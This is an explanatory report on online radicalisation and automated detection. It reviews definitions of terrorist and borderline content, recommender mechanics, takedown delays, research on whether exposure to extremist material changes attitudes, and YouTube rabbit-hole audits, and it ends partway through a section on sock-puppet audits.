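# Online radicalisation and whether automated detection can stop extremist content before it spreads

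## What is online radicalisation, and what happens to a post between upload and removal?

Radicalisation is the process by which a person comes to support or take part in violence for a cause. Online radicalisation is the part of that process that happens on the internet, through the videos and posts a person sees, the groups they join and the people they talk to. The people involved are often young. According to the European Commission's *ProtectEU* (2026), the EU's current agenda against terrorism, almost a third of terrorist suspects in the EU in 2024 were under 20, and the youngest was 12. Governments and social media companies use automated detection as one of their main tools against online radicalisation. This software searches uploads for banned material so that the company can delete it before many people have seen it.

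### Extreme views and violent acts

Neumann (2013), in *The trouble with radicalization*, found hardly any academic references to radicalisation before the early 2000s and linked the term's rise to the attacks of 11 September 2001. At its simplest, he writes, radicalisation means becoming an extremist, but "extremist" can describe what people believe (cognitive radicalisation) or what they do (behavioural radicalisation). Official definitions differ on which they mean. Canada's federal police described a movement from moderate, mainstream beliefs to extremist views, which is only a change in belief. The British government's 2009 definition covers people who come to support terrorism and violent extremism and who, in some cases, go on to join terrorist groups.

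The distinction matters because only a small proportion of people with radical ideas commit violence, a caveat that Pilkington observes invariably accompanies definitions of radicalisation. The psychologist Randy Borum, whom Neumann quotes, argues that many terrorists "are not deeply ideological", so extreme belief is neither sufficient nor necessary for terrorism. Some scholars would therefore use separate terms. The University of Oslo cites a proposal to keep "radicalisation" for the gradual adoption of beliefs about violence and to call the change in behaviour "engagement". Neumann finds the case for studying the two separately "seductively simple" and wants to keep the concept of radicalisation, along with its ambiguity. An experiment in which a video shifts people's opinions has measured a cognitive change, so its results cannot be used to estimate how many attacks the video would cause.

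What counts as extreme also changes over time. Neumann points out that support for gay marriage looked radical in the 1980s, while in many Western countries opposition to it is now called radical. The British definition removes part of that difficulty by tying the word to support for violence, since violence is easier to identify than distance from the mainstream.

### Terrorist, extremist, borderline and conspiratorial content

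Terrorist content is the narrowest of the four categories. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784*, it means material that incites terrorist offences (including by glorifying them), solicits people to commit them or to join a terrorist group, teaches people to make weapons for an attack, or threatens an attack. A bomb-making manual that a supporter posts to help someone carry out an attack is a clear case. The law exempts material shared for education, journalism, art, research or counter-terrorism, and it protects polemical opinions in public debate. The same footage of an attack may therefore be terrorist content on a supporter's channel and lawful in a news report.

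Extremist content is a wider category of material that promotes violence or hatred for an ideological cause. A white supremacist rant that calls for no particular attack is extremist content, but it may be legal. The European Commission acknowledges that EU law has no definition of violent extremism.

Borderline content comes close to breaking a platform's rules without doing so. *Borderline Content* (Saltman and Hunt, 2023), a paper for the industry's Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, distinguishes this company usage ("borderline violative") from an academic one ("borderline illegal"), which covers speech that is lawful but unfit for public forums. Its examples include memes and emojis with a coded meaning that only an in-group understands. An extremist slogan posted as a coded joke reaches the people who recognise it, but moderators have no clear rule to apply. Saltman and Hunt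 report that when platforms tighten their rules on terrorism, extremists post less openly violating material and more that stops just short of breaking the rules.

Conspiratorial content attributes events to a secret plot, and much of it, such as a video accusing doctors of hiding the truth about the flu vaccine, has nothing to do with political violence. The categories can overlap. Holocaust denial, for example, is both a conspiracy theory and a way of spreading hatred. YouTube introduced the term "borderline content" in January 2019 chiefly for conspiracy videos and the like, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Exec Says Some Conspiracy Videos Aren’t “Causing Harm”* (2019). It leaves such videos up but doesn't recommend them, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube doesn’t let its algorithm recommend conspiracy videos* (2022). A fall in "borderline" viewing on YouTube is therefore mainly evidence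 about misinformation, and only weak evidence about propaganda for violence.

Even the legal category of terrorist content has unclear boundaries. For *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed officials who apply the regulation, company staff, and experts from universities and civil society. Most wanted a clearer definition, and they had the most trouble with "glorification". The underlying offences come from criminal law, where courts have time to establish intent, but officials and moderators have little to go on besides the post itself. Some officials said their national law has no concept of glorification and they would not know how to apply it. Several therefore order removal only in clear-cut cases. FRA also found that moderation can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right material often receives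 less scrutiny.

Definitions that require an ideological cause also fit newer forms of violence poorly, because some attackers barely have one. The Brussels Times' *EU outlines tough measures on terrorism-linked online threats to minors* (2026) reports official concern about "nihilistic violent extremism", in which minors can be both victims and perpetrators, and the European Commission describes lone attackers motivated mainly by a fascination with violence. Companies do not agree on definitions either. An early edition of the OECD's *Current approaches to terrorist and violent extremist content*, which surveys the 50 largest content-sharing services, found only five that published reports specifically on such material, and those five used different definitions and methods.

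### How a recommender system fills a feed

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user sees. Large platforms build theirs in much the same way, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay based on engineering papers, company documentation and leaked Facebook files. These systems work in four steps.

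1. A fast, rough filter cuts the mass of available posts down to a few hundred candidates.
2. A trained model estimates how likely this user is to engage with each candidate: to like it, share it, comment on it or keep watching. In effect it asks how similar users responded to similar posts.
3. The system combines those estimates into one score per post and sorts by score.
4. Adjustments follow. The system spreads the feed over several authors and topics, tries out some unfamiliar material, and may push down posts that resemble hate speech or another unwanted category.

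The third step is usually a weighted sum. Suppose a platform gives a like a weight of 1 and a share a weight of 5 (invented figures). Post A has a 5% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a share, so it scores 0.05 + 0.005 = 0.055. Post B has a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a share, so it scores 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07. B ranks higher even though people are less likely to like it. The platform's choice of weights therefore affects which posts spread, and the sum does not measure whether a post is true or harmful. YouTube ranks by expected watch time. Until 2012 it ranked by clicks, and misleading thumbnails became widespread.

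Past behaviour is the system's most important input, but nobody has yet reacted to a new post, so for the first few minutes the system must rely mainly on the post's content. Audience reactions become the main input as they accumulate. X describes a similar process for its "For You" feed, in which software gathers posts from accounts the user follows and from across the platform, and a model ranks them. X released this code in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*.

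The words a user types into a search limit what the platform can return, whereas a recommender can offer almost anything. Someone who finds an extremist video by searching for its title already wanted it, or at least knew of it, while someone who sees it in a feed may not have wanted anything like it. Search and recommendation often work in sequence, because a single search provides data the recommender can use to choose what to offer next.

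### The origin of the "rabbit hole"

In February 2018, The Guardian's *'Fiction is outperforming reality'* described a program by Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer. The program searched for a word, opened a video, then followed and recorded the chain of "up next" suggestions. It had no viewing history, so it recorded YouTube's generic recommendations, which may not match those of any real viewer.

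Five weeks later, Tufekci (2018) popularised the phrase in *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*, an essay in the *New York Times*. She wrote that after she watched videos of Donald Trump's rallies for an article, YouTube began to offer her white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. She opened another account and watched Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, and soon the suggestions included claims that the US government was behind the attacks of 11 September. Videos on vegetarianism led to videos on veganism, and videos on jogging led to videos on ultramarathons. She concluded that YouTube, in pursuit of viewing time, "leads viewers down a rabbit hole of extremism".

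This was one person's experience. The next day, Morris's *Fortune* report *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism* (2018) called it an informal experiment. Tufekci herself wrote that good data were hard to get. Her examples were partisan, conspiratorial and in some cases extremist, but included no terrorist propaganda. By September the explanation had begun to shift from software to people. Columbia Journalism Review's *YouTube’s secret life as an engine for right-wing radicalization* (2018) covered a Data & Society study that described a deliberate effort to radicalise viewers. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues against blaming either the algorithm or willing users alone, because each continually reshapes the other.

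### The life of a post

An extremist video passes through the same stages however viewers find it. At upload, the platform's software compares the file with known banned items and estimates whether new material breaks a rule. YouTube says its automated systems can catch content before any user has seen it. If the software flags nothing, the post goes live and the recommender starts to test it on users.

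Most posts then reach few people. The Knight essay cites research in which fewer than one tweet in 100,000 got 1,000 retweets, and a study of TikTok in which a fifth of an account's videos drew 76% of its views. Slow removal may therefore do almost no harm for most posts and a great deal for a few, and nobody can reliably tell at upload which posts those few will be.

A platform detects a post when software flags it, a user reports it or an outside authority points it out. At YouTube, human reviewers then judge whether flagged content breaks the rules. YouTube allows some otherwise banned material to stay when it serves an educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purpose. If the reviewers remove the post, the company uses it to train its software. By the time reviewers remove a video, other users may have saved it and posted it elsewhere. The Commission wants better tools to stop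 known terrorist material from resurfacing, and Europol, the EU's police agency, plans a shared database of digital fingerprints for that purpose.

The takedown delay, the time between posting and removal, consists of the time it takes to detect a post and the time it then takes to remove it. For example, if a video goes up at 12:00, a viewer reports it at 12:40 and a moderator deletes it at 15:10, detection takes 40 minutes and removal takes another two and a half hours. Better detection software can shorten the first interval, but it does little to shorten the second when the post waits in a queue for a human decision.

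The EU's one-hour rule covers only part of the time between upload and removal. A company has one hour to remove a post after it receives an official removal order, however long the post has been up. If an authority sends the order three days after a video is uploaded and the company obeys in exactly one hour, it has complied with the law, but the video has been public for 73 hours. Before sending a company its first order, an authority must also give it at least 12 hours' notice of the procedure, except in emergencies. Orders are rare. By December 2025, national authorities had sent 2,032, compared with more than 97,900 referrals, which only ask for voluntary removal.

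### The chain of claims

The hope for early detection rests on a sequence of five claims: that extremist material is available on the platform, that the platform shows it to people, that they watch it, that watching changes them, and that removing it early enough prevents that change.

The EU's 2021 regulation calls terrorist content online a "catalyst" for radicalisation, though "not the only factor". The European Commission's 2026 agenda goes further, stating that algorithmic amplification of extremist content furthers radicalisation and that conspiracy theories and borderline content fuel it. This is much more material than the regulation covers, and evidence about one kind of content does not necessarily apply to another. Saltman and Hunt are more cautious. They write that no single cause explains why someone turns to violence, and that many researchers think passive consumption of terrorist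 or extremist material plays a minor role.

Each claim can be false while the others are true. The material may circulate in private chats, which the regulation does not cover and platforms often cannot see. A recommender may show it only to people who already follow its makers. Users may scroll past, since on most platforms they engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts. Those who watch may already be convinced, or may be repelled. The platform may remove the material after its audience has gone, or the removal may send that audience to a copy on another site.

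Simple arithmetic shows how the links depend on one another. Let N be the number of people who would watch a video if it stayed up, s the share of them who have yet to see it when the platform removes it, c the share of those who find a copy elsewhere, and p the chance that watching moves a person towards supporting violence. The number of people whom removal protects is then roughly

N × s × (1 − c) × p.

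With invented values of N = 10,000 viewers, s = 0.3, c = 0.5 and p = 0.001, removal protects 1.5 people. Much faster detection might raise s to 0.9, in which case removal would protect 4.5 people. If p is zero for that kind of content, removal protects no one, however fast it is. A platform can estimate N and s from its own records, but p depends on how watching affects a person, which viewing logs do not record.

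## Does seeing extremist material make people more extreme?

Removing a video early protects viewers only if the video would have changed them. Researchers have looked for such changes in laboratory experiments, surveys, records of what people watched and the files of convicted extremists. Psychologists have several theories of how the change might happen, and each would lead us to expect different evidence.

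### What exposure might do

In 2005 the psychologist Fathali Moghaddam described the route to terrorism as a staircase that narrows towards the top. Almost everyone stays on the ground floor, where people judge whether society treats them fairly. Those who feel wronged climb a floor and look for a peaceful remedy. If they find none, they may climb again, to a floor where leaders turn their anger against an enemy. Higher up they accept a morality that permits killing for the cause, then join an organisation and divide the world into "us" and "them". Very few reach the top and carry out an attack.

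Extremist material could act on people at several of these stages. Footage of dead civilians supplies a grievance, a preacher tells viewers whom to blame, and repeated praise of attackers makes violence look normal. Mainstream news can also supply the grievance. *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes* (Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd, 2022), a review for the Campbell Collaboration, a research network, describes how propagandists select and recirculate news reports of attacks on a group. Researchers call this "hybrid propaganda" and have found it in the histories of radical offenders in Europe. The evidence for normalisation comes partly from hate speech, a related but different kind of content. *Distinct patterns of incidental exposure to and active selection of radicalizing information* (Schumann, Clemmow and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which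 people who repeatedly encountered verbal abuse grew less upset by it, and those who had become less sensitive were also more prejudiced against the victims.

The psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues trace radicalisation to a "quest for significance", the wish to matter and be respected. Humiliation or the prospect of glory can awaken this wish. Whether it leads to violence depends on a narrative that presents violence as the way to earn significance, and on a network of people who believe the narrative and admire those who act on it. Propaganda can provide the narrative, and an online forum the network. The same video should therefore have little effect on a contented viewer but much more on someone who feels worthless and has just found a group that offers respect.

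Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko, also psychologists, reject the single path and draw two separate pyramids. The opinion pyramid rises from people who do not care about a cause, through those who sympathise with it and those who justify violence on its behalf, to those who feel a personal duty to take part. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through legal activists and people who break the law for the cause, to terrorists who attack civilians. People can skip levels in both, and someone high in one is not necessarily high in the other.

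McCauley and Moskalenko argue that radical beliefs don't lead steadily to violence, for two reasons. They estimate that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them. And many of those who do act had no radical ideas beforehand. They followed a friend or lover, or wanted revenge, excitement or status, and adopted the ideology later. An extremist film could therefore give someone the most radical opinions without changing what they do, and people could join a violent group because a friend asked them to, without having seen any such film.

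If radicalisation works like a staircase, extremism should rise with exposure in small steps across the population. Under Kruglanski's theory, exposure should have little effect on most people and a larger effect on a minority. If the two-pyramid model is right, researchers have to measure the effects on opinion and on violence separately.

### Small effects in the laboratory

Wolfowicz and colleagues searched for quantitative studies of media and radicalisation up to August 2020 and found 53, four of them experiments and the rest observational. They analysed cognitive and behavioural radicalisation separately, and counted extreme views as cognitive radicalisation only if they included support for violence or willingness to use it. They then combined the results by meta-analysis, which takes a weighted average across studies.

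The four experiments covered 12 samples and 3,196 people. Typically, the researchers showed some participants material that might radicalise them, showed the others something milder, and compared the two groups' attitudes to violence. The pooled effect was g = 0.08, which means the groups' average scores differed by 0.08 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores spread). A typical participant who saw the material would score higher than about 53% of those who did not, where 50% would mean no effect. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.03 to 0.19, so the data are compatible with no effect and with a modest one.

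Ethics rules limit what researchers may show to volunteers, and only one of the four experiments used an extremist video, a film of about six minutes made by the terrorist group Islamic State (ISIS). The others used political messages with violent or neutral wording, news stories, and clips from action films and from coverage of protests. The result is therefore not a finding about terrorist propaganda. The two samples that concerned Islamist radicalisation gave a larger estimate, g = 0.23, but two samples are too few to show that the difference is real.

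The average is also fragile. The effect was 0.19 in the eight samples where the reviewers could calculate it from the groups' average scores, but −0.10 in the four where they had to use regression results. Among people with an aggressive temperament, the estimate was 0.13, with an interval just above zero (0.01 to 0.25). That fits the idea that exposure affects some people more than others, but the increase from 0.08 to 0.13 is tiny, and aggression is not the same as Kruglanski's need for significance.

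### What a correlation of 0.24 means

The observational studies found a stronger relationship. Most of them asked people what they had seen and what they believed, and correlated the answers. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. General media habits were barely related to cognitive radicalisation, with a correlation of 0.01 for watching television. The correlation was 0.24 for coming across radical content online (passive exposure) and 0.22 for looking for it (active exposure).

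An invented town of 1,000 adults shows what a correlation of about 0.24 looks like.

| | Hold extreme views | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch extremist videos | 32 | 68 | 100 |
| Do not watch | 68 | 832 | 900 |

Of the 100 people who watch, 32% hold extreme views, compared with fewer than 8% of the 900 who do not watch. The relationship is not trivial, even though a correlation of r = 0.24 means that exposure accounts for only about 6% of the variation in views (0.24 squared). Still, most watchers do not hold extreme views, and most of the extremists in this town are among the 900 who do not watch.

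Suppose the videos influence no one. People with extreme views simply like them more, so 32 of the town's 100 extremists watch, compared with 68 of the 900 others. The table would be the same, so we cannot tell from it whether watching makes people extreme (influence) or extreme people choose to watch (self-selection). A third explanation would also fit. Young men with little self-control and a taste for excitement might be more likely both to watch violent material and to approve of violence, without either causing the other.

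To separate these explanations, researchers need to know what people believed before they saw the material. The Campbell review found only two observational studies that followed people over time. One took earlier beliefs into account and found no link between seeing violence in the media and later radical attitudes. That is a single study, and media violence is not the same as extremist content. Still, in two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.24 corresponds to a difference of about half a standard deviation, roughly six times the average effect in the experiments. Some of that gap probably comes from self-selection, and some may come from the experiments, which used mostly mild content and showed it once.

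The correlations with violence were 0.23 for passive exposure to radical content online and 0.28 for active exposure, about as large as those with radical beliefs. This is unusual, because most risk factors predict attitudes better than behaviour. Exposure ranks only around the middle of the known risk factors for radical beliefs, but for violence it is close to some of the strongest, including low self-control (0.28) and radical attitudes (0.30).

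The reviewers suggest this may be because the internet mainly affects people who already hold radical views or are moving towards them, giving them confirmation and contacts that make them more likely to act. If so, exposure would matter most in the step from opinion to action, where McCauley and Moskalenko see the widest gap. But this remains a hypothesis, because the studies behind the figures did not follow a group of radicalised people to see which of them turned violent. The reviewers also found a lack of studies comparing violent with non-violent extremists, and judged the evidence on violence to be poor.

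*The Role of Media Exposure in Youth Radicalization*, a meta-analysis of 26 studies with 49,552 participants under the age of 26, reports an overall correlation of 0.13. Because this figure covers media exposure in general, it can be compared with the Campbell review's 0.08 but not with the figures for radical content online. The correlation was again stronger for online media and for extremist content. *Risk factors for (violent) radicalization in juveniles*, by Emmelkamp, Asscher and colleagues, pooled 30 studies and found significant effects for 15 of 17 kinds of risk factor, with correlations from 0.08 to 0.48, which places 0.13 near the bottom of the range.

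### Seeking the material and stumbling on it

If self-selection explains much of the correlation, people who search for extremist material should differ from people who come across it. *Exposure to Extremist Online Content Could Lead to Violent Radicalization*, an earlier systematic review that found only 11 usable studies, reports that people who actively sought such material seemed to be at higher risk of political violence than those who came across it passively. Schumann and colleagues cite a Belgian survey of teenagers and young adults that found a similar pattern. Respondents who more often came across extremist material online were about twice as likely to report political violence. Those who more often went looking for it were four times as likely to report violence against people and six times as likely to report violence against property.

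Schumann and colleagues then tested the difference themselves. In September 2021 they asked about 1,500 adults, matched to the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity, how often they had come across or looked for material that supports violence for political, religious or social goals. Such material is much closer to extremist content than the partisan videos in many other studies. Of the respondents, 39% had accidentally come across it online, and 14% had searched for it online at least once. Respondents also rated their agreement with statements, such as that they would keep supporting an organisation that sometimes resorts to violence, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

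A statistical procedure sorted the respondents into six groups with similar habits. People who had neither come across extremist material nor looked for it scored 1.8 on average. The two groups who had mostly just come across it scored 2.1 and 2.4, a difference small enough to be due to chance, although people in one group were more likely to have come across it at all. The other three groups had also looked for it. Two of them scored about 2.9, and the third, a small group of people who had very probably both come across it and looked for it, scored 4.2.

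Every group that sought out the material also came across it by accident. This may explain why the Campbell review found nearly equal correlations for passive and active exposure, because survey questions about passive exposure also count people who seek the material.

Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that the survey cannot show whether searching made people more extreme or whether people who were already extreme did the searching. They lean towards treating an active search as a sign of existing commitment. They also draw on the researcher Michael Slater's "reinforcing spiral" model, which allows for both. In this model, people choose material that matches their beliefs, the material keeps those beliefs in mind, and the beliefs guide the next choice. This mostly keeps attitudes stable, but attitudes can harden if people feel that their core beliefs are under threat or if they hardly ever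 encounter other views.

Some of the "seekers" may also have been harmless. They included the 24% who had ever looked for content about people who committed political violence, which could mean watching a documentary.

### Twenty-three minutes on an imitation YouTube

An experiment can avoid self-selection if the researchers, not the viewers, decide which videos are on offer. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a website that looked like YouTube and recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments. They used partisan YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage, and excluded white nationalist and pro-ISIS videos on ethical grounds.

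In the first three experiments, participants gave their opinions and returned about a week later to watch videos. They started with one video and chose each later one from four recommendations, watching up to five in total. Participants were randomly assigned either a balanced list, with two videos on each side of the argument, or a slanted one, with three that agreed with the video they had just seen and one that disagreed. Because assignment was random, any later difference between the groups could be attributed to the recommendations. Participants still chose what to watch, as people do on the real site.

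The slanted list changed what people watched. The share of liberal videos that conservatives chose was 12 percentage points lower with the slanted list than with the balanced one, and the share that liberals chose was 6 points higher. Opinions barely changed. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the researchers found significant shifts only in the third experiment, of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video. Most other comparisons were indistinguishable from zero.

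The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" directly. Real YouTube recommendations did not grow more extreme in the researchers' data, so they built sequences that did. Participants watched either a sequence of steadily more extreme videos about the minimum wage or one that stayed at the same level. The growing extremity made no detectable difference. Whether moderates watched conservative or liberal videos did make a modest difference, as it did in some earlier comparisons, which shows that the method could detect persuasion when it occurred.

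Participants watched for 23 minutes on average. Liu and colleagues surveyed a decade of comparable experiments in the same journal and found a median exposure of only 101 seconds, and many of those short exposures changed attitudes. Their result is good evidence against the claim that one session of slanted recommendations on these topics pushes large numbers of ordinary viewers towards an extreme.

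The experiments are weak evidence about slower or rarer effects. The researchers say they cannot rule out effects from months or years of exposure, or effects on a small, highly susceptible group. An average can easily hide such a group. The smallest average shift that the first three experiments could reliably detect was 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale of length 1. Suppose that one viewer in a thousand is susceptible, and that slanted recommendations move that viewer by 0.5. The average then moves by 0.0005, which is a fortieth of even the lower detection limit. On a platform with two billion users, one in a thousand is two million people.

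Longer experiments on X have found effects, though again with partisan content. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) reported on a ten-day experiment with 1,256 volunteers during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The researchers varied how much anti-democratic and hostile partisan content appeared in people's feeds, and polarisation rose or fell with it. Earlier research on Facebook and Instagram, which their owner Meta funded and took part in, had found no such relationship. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), the paper on the X experiment, attributes the field's mixed results partly to limited cooperation between platforms and researchers and to frequent changes in the ranking software.

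An even longer trial randomly assigned people to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for seven weeks. According to PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026), the algorithmic feed moved opinions to the right, as measured by a survey on topics such as the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. These trials make it harder to argue that feeds cannot change minds. But changing one's opinion about a criminal investigation, or disliking the other party more, falls far short of approving of violence.

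### A year of viewing histories

Chandio and Nithyanand (2025), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, studied a full year of real viewing, without the control of an experiment. They surveyed 1,100 US adults in August 2021 and again in August 2022, and obtained the YouTube histories of those who used the site. For two of five issues (race, abortion, immigration, vaccines and climate change), participants rated statements, adapted from a scale by McCauley and Moskalenko, about supporting groups that break the law or use violence for the participant's own side. These ratings are closer to a measure of radicalisation than opinions about the minimum wage are.

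The researchers labelled people "more extreme" if their score rose by more than about 1.45 points on the seven-point scale, and "unchanged" if their shift was close to average. They then dropped everyone with fewer than 50 recorded videos, which left 52 people labelled more extreme and 286 labelled unchanged. For each video, software counted how many words in the title and transcript signalled anger, grievance and four other traits.

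Over the year, the 52 people who became more extreme watched videos that scored 6.8% higher on anger and 13% higher on grievance than those watched by the 286 whose views did not change. But the 52 saw less anger and grievance as the year went on, which weakens this as evidence that angry content radicalises. Chandio and Nithyanand report drops of 31% for anger and 20% for grievance between the first and last quarters. Their quarter-by-quarter figures imply drops of about 27% and 37%, so the sizes are uncertain, but both measures fell. The 286 saw 11% more anger over the same period.

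If each additional angry video made people slightly more extreme, one would expect the opposite. Other explanations fit better. The 52 may have preferred angry content long before the study began (self-selection), or high exposure may take time to have an effect, which a modest decline would not undo. The histories are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, partly because nobody knows what the participants watched before August 2021, on television or on other platforms.

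The label "more extreme" is also less reliable than it looks. The researchers used whichever of a person's two issues showed the larger rise, and the larger of two changes will tend to be positive even if people's answers vary only at random. By this measure the average participant moved 0.47 points towards extremism, but on single issues the average rise was only between 0.06 and 0.13. Some of the 52 may just have answered differently on the day. The study also left out people who became less extreme, who would have made a useful comparison. If their exposure to anger had fallen as well, the decline would not be evidence about radicalisation.

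The channels that the 52 favoured were mostly news channels from across the political spectrum, including CNN, Fox, MSNBC and The Ben Shapiro Show. They used 40% more angry language than the channels that the 52 watched less than expected. The study therefore links a rise in tolerance for political violence to angry, legal, mostly mainstream video that no system for detecting terrorist content would have removed.

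### What convicted extremists can tell us

Very few participants in any of these studies will ever commit a terrorist offence, but the British prison service has data on people who already have. Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall (2021), in *Exploring the role of the Internet in radicalisation and offending*, studied risk assessments that psychologists and probation officers wrote about nearly all the convicted extremists in custody in England and Wales between October 2010 and the end of 2017. In 235 cases the researchers could tell whether the person had radicalised mainly online, mainly offline or through both. Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall (2022), in *The Internet and radicalisation pathways*, extended the data to 2021, which increased the number of cases to 437. About 72% of the larger sample were Islamist extremists and 18% belonged to the extreme right.

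The share of offenders who had radicalised at least partly online rose from 8% among those sentenced before 2007 to 41% for 2007–09, 79% for 2013–15 and 92% for 2019–21. Most offenders sentenced before 2013 had radicalised mainly offline. Among those sentenced between 2013 and 2018, a mix of online and offline influences was the most common pathway. In the 2021 study, whose files end in 2017, 48% of the offenders had mixed pathways and only 29 of the 235 had radicalised mainly online. By 2019–21 the mainly online pathway had become the most common, although the pandemic lockdowns may account for some of that.

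The trend is weaker evidence that the internet radicalises people than it appears, because the rest of society was going online too. British adults spent about 12 hours a week on the internet in 2007 and more than 28 by April 2020. If extremists' habits had simply changed along with everybody else's, the online share would have risen even without the internet radicalising anyone.

What counts as a crime also affects the numbers. In the 2021 study, 79% of those who had radicalised mainly online had committed a non-violent offence, a category that includes sharing extremist material. When the crime takes place online, the files will show an online pathway.

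Assessors rated the offenders who had radicalised mainly online as the least committed to a group or cause and the least willing to use violence. Those with mixed pathways scored highest on both in the 2021 study. In that study, 63% of the mainly online offenders were alone in the context of their offence, compared with 6% of those with mixed pathways. Kenyon and colleagues concluded that meeting other extremists in person is crucial in moving someone from holding extreme views to acting on them. This agrees with Kruglanski's emphasis on networks and with McCauley and Moskalenko's point that action needs its own explanation.

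In the 2022 study, attackers who had radicalised mainly online were also the least likely to get beyond the planning stage, and the authorities foiled a higher share of their plots. "Attackers" here includes people convicted of preparing an attack that never took place. Some of those who radicalised online may have lacked the help and skills that a group provides. Others may have been easier to catch, since this group was more likely than those who radicalised offline to signal its intentions online. People arrested earlier will also be less committed, so the low ratings may partly reflect good detection and not the weakness of online propaganda. The files also leave out anyone who died in an attack or escaped arrest, and so exclude some of the most successful attackers.

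Even a good sample of offenders cannot show how likely exposure is to lead to an offence. It gives the share of offenders who had online influences, which can be very different from the share of people with online influences who become offenders. When Schumann and colleagues asked UK adults, 39% said they had accidentally come across pro-violence content online. If that share held for the roughly 47 million adults in England and Wales, about 18 million of them would have seen some. Even if all 437 offenders were among them, that would be about one conviction for every 40,000 people who saw the material. Many more may have come to approve of violence without breaking the law, and the files do not include them.

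That rate also would not show that the material caused the offences. To show that, researchers need to know how common the same influences are among similar people who did not offend. Suppose that 92% of offenders had online influences. If 92% of comparable non-offenders had them too, the influences would not distinguish the two groups. If only half of the non-offenders had them, the odds of offending would be about 11 times as high among people with online influences as among people without. The English and Welsh files are consistent with both possibilities.

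A few studies in the Campbell review compare terrorists with other people. Their pooled correlation between passive exposure and terrorism was 0.13, compared with 0.32 in studies of self-reported political violence. The lower figure is hard to interpret because half of the results for passive exposure measured general social media use rather than contact with radical content.

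## Do recommendation algorithms lead people to extremist content?

Many of the UK adults whom Schumann and colleagues surveyed had come across pro-violence material online by accident. A friend may have shared it, a news site may have linked to it, or a recommender system may have put it in their feed. People who talk about "rabbit holes" usually mean the recommender, and they combine three claims that can be true or false independently: that it shows people more of what they already watch (reinforcement), that it moves them on to more extreme material (escalation), and that it brings such material to people who had no interest in it (recruitment).

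Reinforcing existing interests is close to a recommender's purpose, and someone who watches football videos may welcome more of them. A recommender would be a cause of radicalisation if it led viewers to more extreme material (escalation) or introduced extremist material to people who had shown no interest in it (recruitment). These effects are much harder to test, because researchers need to know what the same person would have watched without the recommender. They have tried to find out using public comments, automated accounts, volunteers' browsing records and bots that copy real users. None of these studies measured terrorist content. Most counted videos from partisan or conspiratorial channels, and the closest any came to extremist content was white supremacist channels and male-supremacist influencers.

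### Commenters who moved between channels

YouTube does not publish who watched what, but its comments are public. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) draws on 72 million comments, written by about six million accounts under 330,925 videos from 349 channels. The researchers sorted the channels by hand into 68 ordinary media channels and three other communities. The mildest was the "Intellectual Dark Web", academics and podcast hosts who debate subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily holding extreme views. The "alt-lite" were activists who deny being white supremacists but flirt with white supremacist conspiracy theories. The "alt-right" channels promoted ideas such as a state for white people only, and they are the only group whose videos come close to extremist content.

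The researchers followed accounts that had commented only on the two milder communities, the alt-lite and the Intellectual Dark Web, through later years. Of the 2017 group that they could still trace in 2018, about 12%, or more than 60,000 accounts, commented on at least one alt-right video. The figure was about 5% for people who had commented only on media channels. The researchers could also trace roughly 40% of the alt-right's 2018 commenters back to people who had once commented only on the milder communities, and no more than 6% to the media channels. About three times as many came from the alt-lite as from the Intellectual Dark Web.

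Some people did move from milder channels to white supremacist ones. The commenters also seem to have agreed with what they watched, since only five of the 900 random comments the researchers read criticised the video. But the comments don't show whether people found the channels through recommendations, searches, links or guest appearances on milder channels. The alt-right channels also published more videos, up from 958 in 2015 to 5,843 in 2018, so there were far more for people to come across, although media commenters had the same new videos available and moved less.

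Between May and July 2019, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues recorded what YouTube suggested to visitors who had not logged in. They then simulated visitors who started on one channel and followed suggestions at random for five steps. About one in 25 of those who started on an alt-lite channel and followed channel suggestions reached an alt-right channel. Among those who followed video suggestions, only about one in 2,000 did, though the researchers trust that figure less because most video suggestions led outside their sample and the simulation had to ignore them. They make no bold claims about the recommender because they had only a few months of data and their simulated visitors had no viewing history, which YouTube uses to tailor its suggestions.

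### Bots that follow every suggestion

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers give automated accounts a set watch history and record what a platform shows them. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) ran 100,000 such accounts on YouTube for *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. Each account watched 100 videos from one political position, from very left to very right, for 30 seconds each. It then loaded the homepage, opened a video and followed the "up next" suggestion 20 times in a row.

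To score a video, the team looked at who had shared it on Twitter and which well-known partisans those people followed. If they followed R figures on the right and L on the left, the video's slant was

(R − L) / (R + L),

which runs from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right). A video whose sharers followed 30 figures on the right and 10 on the left (invented numbers) would score 20/40, or +0.5.

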